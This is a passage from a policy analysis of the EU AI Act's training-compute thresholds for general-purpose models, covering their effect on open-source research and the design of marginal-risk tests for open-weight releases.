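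Other critics think capability is too narrow a target. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that a model with modest capabilities can do widespread damage if enough institutions rely on it, for example by spreading the same bias through hiring and lending. The EU's Digital Services Act singles out online platforms by reach, with a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the Union. A training-compute threshold can miss a small model built into critical infrastructure and include a very large one that few people use.

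Reach would be hard to measure for open-weight models, since developers can't count the people who run them on their own machines. The measurement would also come too late, because a model has no users until it is released.

### The dispute since 2024

In 2024, Heim and Koessler defended training compute as a first filter. Regulators would use it to decide which models deserve a closer look, then use other evidence, such as tests of the finished model, to decide what the provider must do. On this view, it is not a serious problem that compute is a rough guide, because regulators would not base final decisions on it.

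Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that the relation between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changing too fast, for a fixed number to work. Better data, better training methods and more time spent on answers were all making small models stronger. Hooker preferred thresholds that move with the field, combined with other measures of risk. (Cohere builds models itself, so it had an interest in where governments put the line.)

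Hooker's factual claims have mostly held up. DeepSeek-V3 came out within months, and Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate and Kaplan's statement also support them. According to Hacker and colleagues, gains in efficiency and in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, challenged the EU's method before the Commission had properly put it into practice.

But compute can still work as a first filter if regulators set the threshold low enough. A low threshold produces more false alarms, but a closer review can correct them, whereas risky models that fall below the threshold get no review. The EU has made a low threshold harder to maintain by applying the full set of risk duties to every model above it, unless the provider persuades the Commission that its model doesn't belong there. False alarms are then expensive, so providers and their governments push for a higher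 threshold, which misses more risky models.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not go past each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects gains in training efficiency. However, Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at science and coding. Neither was proposing loss as a measure for EU law. To use it there, a regulator would have to make every developer measure loss on the same text in the same way.

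### False alarms and misses

A compute threshold can catch models that don't belong in the top class (false alarms) and leave out models that do (misses). Which kind of error is growing depends on whether the top class means the best models of the day or models above a fixed level of danger.

The Act defines the class by comparison with "the most advanced models", a level the European Commission says is not fixed. On that definition, false alarms are growing. Llama 3.1 405B was among the best open-weight models in July 2024 and is far from the best in December 2026, but it is still above the threshold. The compute behind leading models was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, so an exceptional amount soon becomes routine. Tens of models can't all be among the most advanced, yet in April Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a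 looming test* that this many were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months.

Under a fixed standard, by contrast, a compute threshold misses more risky models but raises fewer false alarms as training gets more efficient. Suppose the EU wants to examine any model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Developers can reach that ability with less and less compute, so more of these models fall below the threshold. Each new model above the threshold gets more out of its compute than the last, so fewer models are flagged that lack the ability.

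The evidence for false alarms is more direct because it comes from counting models. The evidence for misses consists of a trend in efficiency and a few benchmark comparisons, and none of it documents a disaster caused by a model below the compute threshold. Misses are still the bigger worry for open weights, because nobody can recall a model after its release, while a provider can contest a false alarm.

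### Will the Commission move the line?

Raising the compute threshold removes false alarms but adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse, so a single new number can't fix both problems. Governments have mostly pressed for raising it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption.

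In October 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre published an outside study of the question, which doesn't represent the Commission's position. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose adjusting the threshold through regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. They also propose that providers notify the Commission when they commit the resources for their main training run. Heim is a co-author, so the defenders of compute thresholds have accepted much of Hooker's complaint about fixed numbers.

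Regular reviews would keep the threshold closer to the frontier but make it harder for providers to plan, because a training run takes months and the threshold could change before it ends. The Commission could avoid this by judging each model against the threshold in force on the day its main training run began.

In February 2026 the press obtained a list of the Commission's priorities for the year. *AI View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that a change to the threshold was tentatively scheduled for 2026, while further work on the qualitative criteria for designating models was unlikely to be finished that year. By April, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. The July amendments to the Act left the threshold at 10^25.

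Those priorities should be reversed if missing risky models is the more serious problem. A higher threshold would mainly relieve providers whose models have fallen behind the frontier. To deal with a capable model at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission has to designate it individually, and it has put off work on the criteria for doing that.

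## Does the compute threshold burden open science?

So far, the upper compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP hardly burdens open science, because every open-weight model above it in the best available count comes from a company. Researchers do cross the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but there an openly licensed project needs only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. Open developers argue that compute thresholds burden researchers and non-profits, who publish the most and can least afford compliance. That argument is getting stronger, because one publicly funded model has already reached two thirds of the upper threshold.

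### Who is above 10^25?

Epoch AI, which tracks how developers train their models, has identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, in a list running to about mid-2025. According to Osborne, the count was 25 in February of that year. At least four of the 33 have downloadable weights: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, Mistral Large 2 and xAI's Grok-2. None of the 33 comes from a university or a research non-profit.

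Many of these figures are rough. When developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models with known compute. It also couldn't rule out that another 22 models exceed the threshold. It searched hardest among seven companies known to own enough chips, so it could have missed a university project, but academics who use thousands of chips for months usually publish a paper about the work.

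Later models are harder to count because developers don't always disclose the figures needed to estimate training compute. Tramel keeps a table of flagship open-weight models up to February 2026, with active weights and training tokens where they are disclosed. Databricks' DBRX has 36 billion active weights and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, which implies about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok-1's compute can't be calculated this way because xAI never disclosed the number of tokens. Kimi K3 may be above the threshold too, but its developer, Moonshot, is also a company.

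The threshold covers few models and takes the open-source relief away from even fewer, because some of those it covers would not qualify for the relief anyway. Llama 3.1's licence fails the Commission's test, as does Mistral Large 2's, which requires a separate licence for commercial use.

### How close do public projects come?

The two best-known fully open projects sit between the thresholds.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
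|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Swiss public consortium | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | US non-profit | Up to 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% |
| Olmo 3 32B | US non-profit | About 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public consortium | 6.7 × 10^24 | 67% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | 1.8 × 10^25 | 180% |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 | 210% |
| Grok-2 | xAI | 3.0 × 10^25 | 300% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |

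The Allen Institute for AI's technical report *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes OLMo models with up to 32 billion weights, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the next generation took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips from the start of training to the final evaluation, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The table's figure for that run is based on 50% utilisation, but even at 100% the run would have reached only 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

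Apertus is much closer to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In the model's technical report, Hernández-Cano, Hägele, Huang and colleagues (2025) put training for the 70-billion-parameter version at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and about 6 million chip-hours. If the chips have the same peak speed as an H100, they averaged about 32% of it. At the 50% in the Commission's example, the same chip-hours would have come to 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, and the EU would have presumed that a Swiss university model posed a systemic risk.

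The relief exempts the Apertus team from writing a technical file, but the team has published most of what would go in one. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe the architecture, training stages, data sources and data filters, and estimate that the main run used 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The team also released its code, test suites and copies of the model from intermediate stages of training.

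The Swiss National AI Institute (2026) has also completed the public training summary for Apertus 1.5, which the relief doesn't waive. The summary lists the institute's contact details but no representative in the EU, which the institute would need without the relief because it is Swiss.

The reported chip-hours, like the cost of Olmo 3, are for training, so they don't show how much work compliance took. The technical report lists about a hundred contributors, including two advisers from Vischer, a Swiss law firm. The team also removed pages from older web data if the sites had since opted out of AI crawling. Respecting opt-outs is part of the copyright duty, and it may well have taken more effort than writing the waived documents would have.

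### Why the lower threshold is 10^23

The European Commission first proposed a much lower threshold. In its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), a draft issued for comment in April, the AI Office suggested presuming that a model was general-purpose if it could generate text or images and was trained with more than 10^22 FLOP. The draft based this on four unnamed models with roughly one billion to a few billion weights. Training the two smallest had taken 3 × 10^21 and 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

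The final guidelines in July omitted both and set a threshold ten times higher. In a footnote, the European Commission explains that the draft's examples below 10^23 included models that academic groups or research non-profits had trained purely for research, which made them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. It added six other models, all above 10^23.

The change matters to small research groups because a single research grant can pay for 10^22 FLOP. At the 2024 rental prices used earlier, that much compute would cost about $40,000, compared with about $400,000 for 10^23 FLOP.

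The Commission's reasoning is a little odd, however, because it discarded models based on who had trained them, then wrote a criterion that does not depend on this. Apertus and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo models are also non-commercial and above the new threshold, but they avoid the paperwork because of their licences.

### When does a fine-tuner become a provider?

Most researchers adapt someone else's model rather than train their own. The April draft guidelines would have made them providers once they used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, however large the original model was. The final guidelines set the limit at a third of the compute used to train the original model.

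Suppose a university hospital continues training Apertus 70B on a billion tokens of medical text. At about 6 × 70 billion operations per token, this takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. To become a provider, the hospital would need to use a third of Apertus's original compute, which is about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or over 5,000 times as much. That would take more than 5 trillion tokens and cost about $2.5 million, assuming 50% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Under the draft, the hospital would have become a provider at about 7 billion tokens, which would have cost around $3,400.

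According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, even a fine-tuner that crosses the limit normally has to document only its own changes and new data. If the model has systemic risk, however, the fine-tuner takes on the full set of risk duties. Crossing the limit with Llama 3.1 405B would take about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP of further training, more than the systemic-risk threshold itself.

However, a developer's secrecy can lower the limit for people who build on its model. If a fine-tuner doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the European Commission sets the limit at a third of 10^23 FLOP instead, provided the original has no systemic risk. Mistral hasn't disclosed how many tokens it used to train Mistral Large 3, so someone adapting that model might have to stop at about 135 billion tokens, which is still a lot of text.

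### Can publishing a paper place a model on the market?

Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *Position* that the Act's exemptions for science stop at publication, which may also worry research groups. The paper was first posted in 2025 and presented at ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The two Tübingen researchers analyzed the exemptions using standard methods of legal interpretation and drew a flowchart to help scientists check their own projects. They did not survey researchers or measure costs.

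They argue from the wording of the Act, which exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and does not apply to research and development before a model is placed on the market. But conferences encourage researchers to publish their code and models with their papers, and a free upload can count as placing a model on the market. A team that does only research could therefore lose the exemption by following its field's norms.

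One objection is that a university isn't engaged in commercial activity, which the Act requires for a model to count as placed on the market. Wernick and Meding reply that "commercial" probably has a broad meaning, because the Act expressly covers public authorities and protects fundamental rights as well as product safety. Under EU guidance on product law, non-profits can act commercially, depending on factors such as how regularly they supply goods, but occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists are exempt. A doctoral student's single upload therefore seems unlikely to count as commercial, but the answer is less clear for an institute that releases a new flagship model every year.

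The Commission doesn't accept research-only licences as open source. Researchers who label a model "for research only" to protect themselves would therefore lose the relief if they turned out to be providers after all.

Wernick and Meding put the chance that the Act will influence research at over 50%, by analogy with the slow spread of the EU's data protection law through medicine. They admit that research organisations are an unlikely enforcement priority. Their greater worry, which is plausible, is that university lawyers will advise against publication to be safe. Their warning that researchers would face the same requirements as Meta or Google is overstated for general-purpose models, because most academic models are trained with far less than 10^23 FLOP and open models above that threshold keep the relief. The warning is stronger for high-risk systems, such as a tool for screening job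 applicants, which the open-source exemption does not cover.

### Few developers on Hugging Face mention the Act

If the Act were already burdening open developers, they would presumably complain about it where they publish. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched for mentions of the Act in public repositories created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers. They covered more than 4.2 million repository cards (the pages describing a model, dataset or app), a million discussions and about 70 million file changes. Two coders labelled every match by hand and agreed 96% of the time.

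Removing false matches, many of them from the language code for Arosi, left 1,394 cards (about one in 3,000), 41 discussions and 132 file changes. Of the 1,012 model cards, 955 contained short statements about compliance or responsibility, such as a notice to European users that the Act applies to them. Only nine cards across the site contained a claim that the Act did not apply, and one of those incorrectly described the Commission's 10^23 guideline as part of the Act.

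One discussion does support the open developers. In it, Stability AI said it had retired its image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. But Stability AI is a company, and it was also tidying up its range of old models at the time.

The lack of visible signs of a burden is weak evidence either way, because most uploads are too small for the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and a group that decided not to publish would leave no record. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some developers are relying on the open-source relief without meeting its conditions. They cite earlier research in which only 37.8% of models on the site declared a machine-readable licence. So the immediate problem for many small developers may be a missing licence file.

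### Could a university afford the risk duties?

Supporters of the threshold say that a developer able to spend 10^25 FLOP on training a model can afford to test it. At 50% utilisation, that much compute takes about 5.6 million hours on H100 chips, or $11 million at $2 an hour. The Commission's guidelines give no cost estimate for the risk duties. As an illustration, employing five specialists for a year at $200,000 each would cost $1 million, about 9% of the compute cost. A company could pay that and reuse much of the work for its next model.

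A university may never have had the $11 million in cash. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre supported Apertus with a grant of computing time on its public machine, and the project couldn't use spare chip-hours to pay safety testers. The duties also last as long as the model does, while research grants run out. Hiring outside evaluators may be difficult too, since the European Commission says the market for them is still developing and their methods may be inconsistent.

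This is a good objection to the claim that compute proves wealth, but it doesn't show that public projects lack the means to manage risk. The Apertus team included lawyers and computer security specialists. Before release, it ran safety benchmarks in a dozen languages and tested by hand for risks including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that they found nothing serious enough to delay publication. The risk duties would require much more than this, but the team could build on the work it has done.

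A public project also has a cheaper option. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, using benchmark scores or, before training is complete, forecasts of them. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. The companies behind the best open-weight models would struggle to make this case, since Epoch AI finds that those models have trailed closed ones by an average of only about four months since January 2026. Apertus could make it easily, since at release it performed only about as well as a Llama model that was more than a year old.

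The weakness of this route is that a university would have to comply with the duties while it waited for an answer, because making the argument does not suspend them. The guidelines set no deadline for an answer.

### What happens as budgets grow

The wait could soon matter. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a repeat of the 70-billion-weight run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about four and a half months, using fewer than half of the Swiss machine's 10,752 chips. Further training counts towards the same total, so another 7 or 8 trillion tokens would take the existing Apertus 70B over the threshold.

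Raising the threshold would spare such a project, but companies would benefit first. A threshold of 2.5 × 10^25, for example, would release Nemotron-4 340B and Mistral Large 2 from the presumption, but no existing university model. The Commission would do better to decide a public project's case before training ends, which the rules already allow if the project notifies early. Public supercomputing centres could also set aside money for safety testing whenever they grant a project enough computing time to cross the threshold.

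## What would a marginal-risk test measure, and could a regulator run it?

A marginal-risk test would measure how much more harm people could do with a newly released model than without it. A model adds very little risk by repeating dangerous instructions that anyone can find in a library, but it adds a lot if it lets an amateur do something dangerous that used to take a specialist, even if its licence is permissive and its training compute was modest.

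Marginal risk is closer to what worries the EU than a model's licence or training compute. A regulator could probably run the test for a few well-defined threats, as long as the law fixed in advance what to compare each model with. The test could not measure small increases in the chance of a rare catastrophe, so in those cases the result would mostly depend on who has to prove what.

### Six steps, with phishing as the example

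Kapoor and colleagues based their 2024 framework on threat modelling, a method from computer security. Suppose a developer plans to release an open-weight model, and the worry is that criminals will use it for spear phishing, which means sending each victim a fraudulent email tailored to them. This example follows the framework's six steps, using invented figures.

1. *Threat identification.* The assessor names the attack, the attackers and their resources. Here a gang of five with one good graphics card writes to hospital staff to steal their passwords. A foreign intelligence service would need a separate analysis, because it has more money and better people.
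2. *Existing risk.* Gangs already write these emails by hand. Suppose 10% of the staff who receive one give away their password.
3. *Existing defences.* Email filters catch some phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. Suppose they stop half, so that 5% of the emails sent succeed.
4. *Evidence of marginal risk.* In a drill, the assessor sends some staff emails written with the model and others emails written without it. If 16% fall for the model's emails, the rise is 6 points, or 3 points once the filters have stopped half.
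5. *Ease of defending against new risks.* The hospital can respond, for example by buying a better filter or replacing passwords with physical security keys. If the response is cheap and quick, the added risk may not last.
6. *Uncertainty and assumptions.* The assessor writes down what could make the answer wrong. Testers in a drill may write worse emails than real criminals, and the cost of running the model will probably fall.

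The test's result depends heavily on what is counted in the first step. Suppose a gang sends 100 handwritten emails a day and gets five passwords. If the model lets it send 2,000 a day, it gets 160 passwords, but a test that measured only the success rate would show a rise of just 3 percentage points, from 5% to 8%.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven misuse studies and found six incomplete. The phishing study, for instance, did not cover existing defences, marginal risk or its own uncertainty. They add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show on its own that open models increase the risk.

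They also assessed two threats themselves, judging the marginal risk as of early 2024 to be low for finding software flaws automatically and considerable for making fake sexual images of real people. A regulator would therefore need to judge each threat separately, since a single score could hide one serious risk among several low ones.

The framework sets no threshold for how much added risk is too much, and Kapoor and colleagues say it isn't a complete method for deciding on a release. It doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

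### Compared with what?

The framework's baseline is the risks and defences that would exist without open models, which makes sense for judging open models as a group. To judge a single release, a regulator has to decide whether the baseline should include open models that people have already downloaded. If the law forbade a rise of more than 3 points in the success rate before filtering, that decision could determine whether a release passed.

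| What the gang could use otherwise | Success rate without the new model | With the new model | Rise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 10% | 16% | 6 points | Fails |
| Closed models that refuse some requests | 12% | 16% | 4 points | Fails |
| The best open model already released | 14% | 16% | 2 points | Passes |

The choice of baseline also explains some of the disagreement about biology. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study which found that open models could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic. Other researchers pointed out that the information was already on the internet. Both claims can be true, because only the second compares the models with a web search.

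In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, list further baselines, including human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the developer's own previous model and a rival's model. They think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure but object to using rivals' models as the baseline.

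A marginal-risk test could pass a very dangerous model if it compared the open release with the same model kept on the developer's servers. Kapoor and colleagues allow this comparison, and it seems to suit a rule about openness because it isolates what publishing the weights adds. But if the closed version's filters were useless, publishing the weights would add almost no risk, so the model would pass.

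### Five releases that each pass

Suppose the regulator always compares a new model with the best open model already available. Five developers release models one after another, and each release raises the gang's success rate by 2 points.

| Release | Success rate afterwards | Rise over the previous release | Rise over the original 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 14% | 2 points | 4 points |
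| 3 | 16% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 4 | 18% | 2 points | 8 points |
| 5 | 20% | 2 points | 10 points |

All five models stay within the 3-point limit, but the gang ends up succeeding twice as often. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model added little. A developer could deliberately keep a stronger model within the limit by publishing four weaker versions first.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 machine-learning workshop paper, warns of this. It contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and the paper recommends that developers state their choice clearly.

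The obvious fix is to set the baseline at a fixed date. If the regulator compares every release with the original 10%, the first passes and the other four fail. A 3-point limit then works as an absolute ceiling of 13%, whatever order the models are released in.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a dated baseline of this kind. One of its danger thresholds concerns a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. The policy gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for comparison.

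A dated baseline also keeps a provider's result from depending on its rivals' releases. Under a moving baseline, the first developer to reach a dangerous ability faces the strictest test, and the next passes easily because the first model is already out. This gives developers a reason to wait for a reckless rival to release first.

The best argument for a moving baseline is that a fixed one can block models for little benefit. If a developer outside the EU's reach publishes the model with the 20% success rate anyway, stopping a European university from releasing one with a 16% rate would protect hardly anyone from phishing.

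One solution is to use a baseline fixed at a set date to decide who must assess the risks, and current alternatives to decide which safeguards are worth requiring. The university would have to assess the risks, but it could argue that withholding its model would achieve nothing.

### Would attackers really switch?

Even that argument assumes the gang would otherwise use the 20% model. Williams and colleagues say the argument holds only if attackers know about the more dangerous model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

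They consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold. Criminals may stick with a famous model because they don't know that an obscure one would help them more, or because the obscure one needs better hardware. Two models may also have different strengths, so that criminals use one to find victims and the other to write the emails.

The argument mostly fails for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault harms more people, unless it takes users from the first. Williams and colleagues make the same point about models that might escape human control. If each carries a 1% chance of disaster, two together carry almost 2%.

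The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* calls the idea an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It asks the reader to imagine a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. This is a better argument against the excuse than against measuring marginal risk. If ten other laboratories are equally careless, the monthly chance of at least one pandemic is about 9.6%. An eleventh raises it to about 10.5%, so its marginal risk is about 0.9 percentage points, nearly the full 1%, and it would fail an honest marginal-risk test.

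A regulator shouldn't accept "someone else already does it" as a complete answer. The argument is reasonable for misuse if attackers can easily get the other developer's model and would gain nothing from having both, but it is usually a bad argument for accidents and loss of control.

### What can a regulator find out before release?

Actual harm appears only after release, when nobody can recall the weights. The test therefore has to rely on experiments before release, where small differences are hard to measure.

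The first release in the series raises the success rate from 10% to 12%. To detect that rise, the drill would need about 3,800 people in each group, assuming the usual 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% chance of noticing a real effect. Proving that the rise is below the 3-point limit would take about 12,000 people in each group. A large hospital chain could manage the smaller drill, because sending test emails is cheap.

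Trials of that size aren't feasible for biological weapons. Each participant needs weeks of supervised work, and researchers have to use harmless stand-ins because asking volunteers to make a real pathogen would be unethical. With 50 people in each group and success rates around 10%, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, four times the 3-point limit, so the trial could detect a huge effect but would be too imprecise to enforce the limit.

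Benchmarks are much cheaper to run. If a new model scores no higher than an older one on every relevant test, it probably doesn't help attackers more, and the regulator doesn't have to estimate how many attacks would succeed. This works for weak models and those that only match older ones, but it doesn't settle what to do about a model that scores higher.

The developer's own tests are a weak basis for a legal decision, since the developer wants to release the model. They can also be inconclusive. Williams and colleagues note that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it hadn't established whether the model had crossed a danger threshold. Developers know even less about their rivals' models, because published test results may not be comparable and safeguards are partly secret.

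Comparing rival models is difficult mostly because a competitor is asked to do it, so a regulator is better placed to make these comparisons. It can download any open-weight model and test it alongside the new one, with the same questions and the same people. If the baseline includes closed models, the AI Office can use its legal powers to demand information and carry out evaluations.

Staffing is a bigger constraint. In a statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. A unit of that size could examine a few important releases a year, but not every language model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP.

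### How the US government and AI companies have used it

The US government has used marginal risk to choose a policy on open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had to report to the president on the subject. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), considered restricting open weights, promoting them, or watching for danger and preparing to respond.

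NTIA chose the last option and recommended no restrictions for now. It wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence, and to remain able to limit access to future models. On public safety, NTIA looked at two threats: cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

NTIA's report covered open weights in general and set no limit that an individual model could fail, although it is often treated as a precedent for a marginal-risk test. NTIA wrote that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). In effect, the report put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to restrict a release.

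Companies have also applied the idea of marginal risk to their own models. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to rivals' models. Amazon's baseline is existing research and tools such as internet search, while Microsoft's also includes open-weight models.

Meta's framework was the most permissive on this point. Under it, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither reaches the threshold, because an attacker could have used the other.

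Williams and colleagues compare marginal-risk reasoning to the case of a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five owners liable.

In the April 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would do so only if it confirmed that the situation had changed, announced the adjustment, judged that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and kept its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These limits are sensible, but standards can still fall a long way if every company stays just above the least careful one.

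Anthropic had a similar clause in 2025. Its 2026 policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow the stricter measures only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It argues that if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development.

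In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI prefers this honesty to promises a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. One safeguard is that Anthropic's regular risk reports are meant to cover absolute risk even where marginal risk is small, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Readers could then see total risk rising even if no single model added much.

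### The EU's own version

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice already contains a limited marginal-risk test. The chapter is voluntary and applies only to models with systemic risk, so it does not affect who gets the open-source relief. It is still the most useful template for a legal rule, because it specifies what counts as a fair comparison.

Appendix 2 lets a provider treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". Under the text reproduced by Future of Life Institute, the reference model has to meet three conditions:

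- It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
- The provider knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then not introduce a materially different way of causing the harm. Its benchmark scores must all be "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model, although the provider may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. There must also be no known difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. If the provider is unsure about any of this, it must add a wide enough safety margin.

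The provider of a model that qualifies has fewer obligations: it doesn't need independent outside evaluators, and it doesn't have to update its report every six months or publish a summary of it. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains a large model and two smaller ones together. If the company shows that the large model is safe, it can rely on that result for a smaller one with similar safeguards.

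These conditions make the ratchet much harder to start. A model that passed only by comparison seems unable to serve as the next reference, because its provider skipped parts of the full assessment. If a reference model loses its status, a provider relying on it has six months to find another or complete the full assessment. The weak point is the exception for models from before July 2025, some of which nobody had assessed to this standard.

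The conditions also limit comparisons with rivals' models. A provider automatically knows enough about its own models, but for another provider's model it needs all the information required for a full assessment, including the weights. Downloading a rival's open model doesn't supply all of that information. Williams and colleagues, one of whom helped lead the drafting of the code, still think it is unclear whether providers may use rivals' models as a baseline for safety risks.

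An open-weight developer probably couldn't use its own closed model as the reference, even if the two scored the same. The open model would lack the closed one's filters and monitoring, which is a known difference in safeguards.

The chapter sets a looser test for theft. A model is exempt from the security measures if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one. But the open model doesn't have to be safe, so one unsafe release can exempt every weaker model from the security measures.

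European transport law has traditionally used a stricter test, known by its French initials as GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing one. Because the test allows no increase in risk, small increases can't add up. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers.

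### What a legal rule would have to specify

A workable rule would have to settle at least six things.

| Element | A workable choice |
|---|---|
| Threat | A short list, such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, with the type of attacker named |
| Baseline | The tools available on a fixed date, tested against today's defences |
| Evidence | Benchmarks for every model covered, and trials with people only for those that score above a reference model |
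| Assessor | An outside evaluator with no financial ties to the provider, reporting to the AI Office |
| Deadline | A decision before release, within a fixed number of weeks |
| Burden of proof | On the provider if the model scores above the reference, otherwise on the AI Office |

The fixed date would eventually become outdated, so it would need reviewing. The Commission could review it every two years, the interval the chapter's drafters suggested for the code. Moving the date would then be an open decision to accept more risk, rather than an accidental result of successive releases.

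The code already calls for evaluators to match the skills of likely attackers, which for open weights includes retraining the model to remove its safeguards. It treats 20 working days as enough for most evaluations. A provider that searched early and found no qualified outside evaluators can go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty. Small companies can ask the AI Office for help.

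Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weakest. In a trial with 50 people in each group, a provider that had to prove its model raised the success rate by less than 3 percentage points would usually fail, even if the model added nothing. If the AI Office instead had to prove a rise of more than 3 points, it would usually fail even when a model doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%. For biological weapons, the law would do better to set a ceiling on what the model can do in tests, with a safety margin below it, than to depend on a few points of added risk that such trials can't reliably measure.

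The law would also have to say what happens if the AI Office misses its deadline. If the only question is who writes the documents, the provider should get the relief by default, because a mistake would do little harm. But if the question is whether a potentially dangerous model needs a full risk assessment, a missed deadline shouldn't count as permission to publish the weights.

If the test determined only who gets the open-source relief, evaluators would spend a month finding out whether a developer had to write about 3,000 words and appoint a representative. That much work makes sense only if the result also determines which developers must assess and reduce risk.

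## How much risk have open-weight releases been found to add?

Open-weight models released in 2026 have clearly raised the level of hacking skill that anyone can download. In biology, the most detailed study of a single release found at most a small increase in risk, but that study is from August 2025 and the model it tested is now well behind the best. Tests of the leading releases provide almost no information about fraud or fake sexual images.

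The research has improved a lot since early 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues found six of the seven misuse studies they examined incomplete. Governments and developers now test new and old models on the same tasks, the kind of comparison a marginal-risk test would need. These comparisons mostly measure what a model can do, though, and tracing actual attacks to a particular release is much harder.

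### Browser attacks for $1,000

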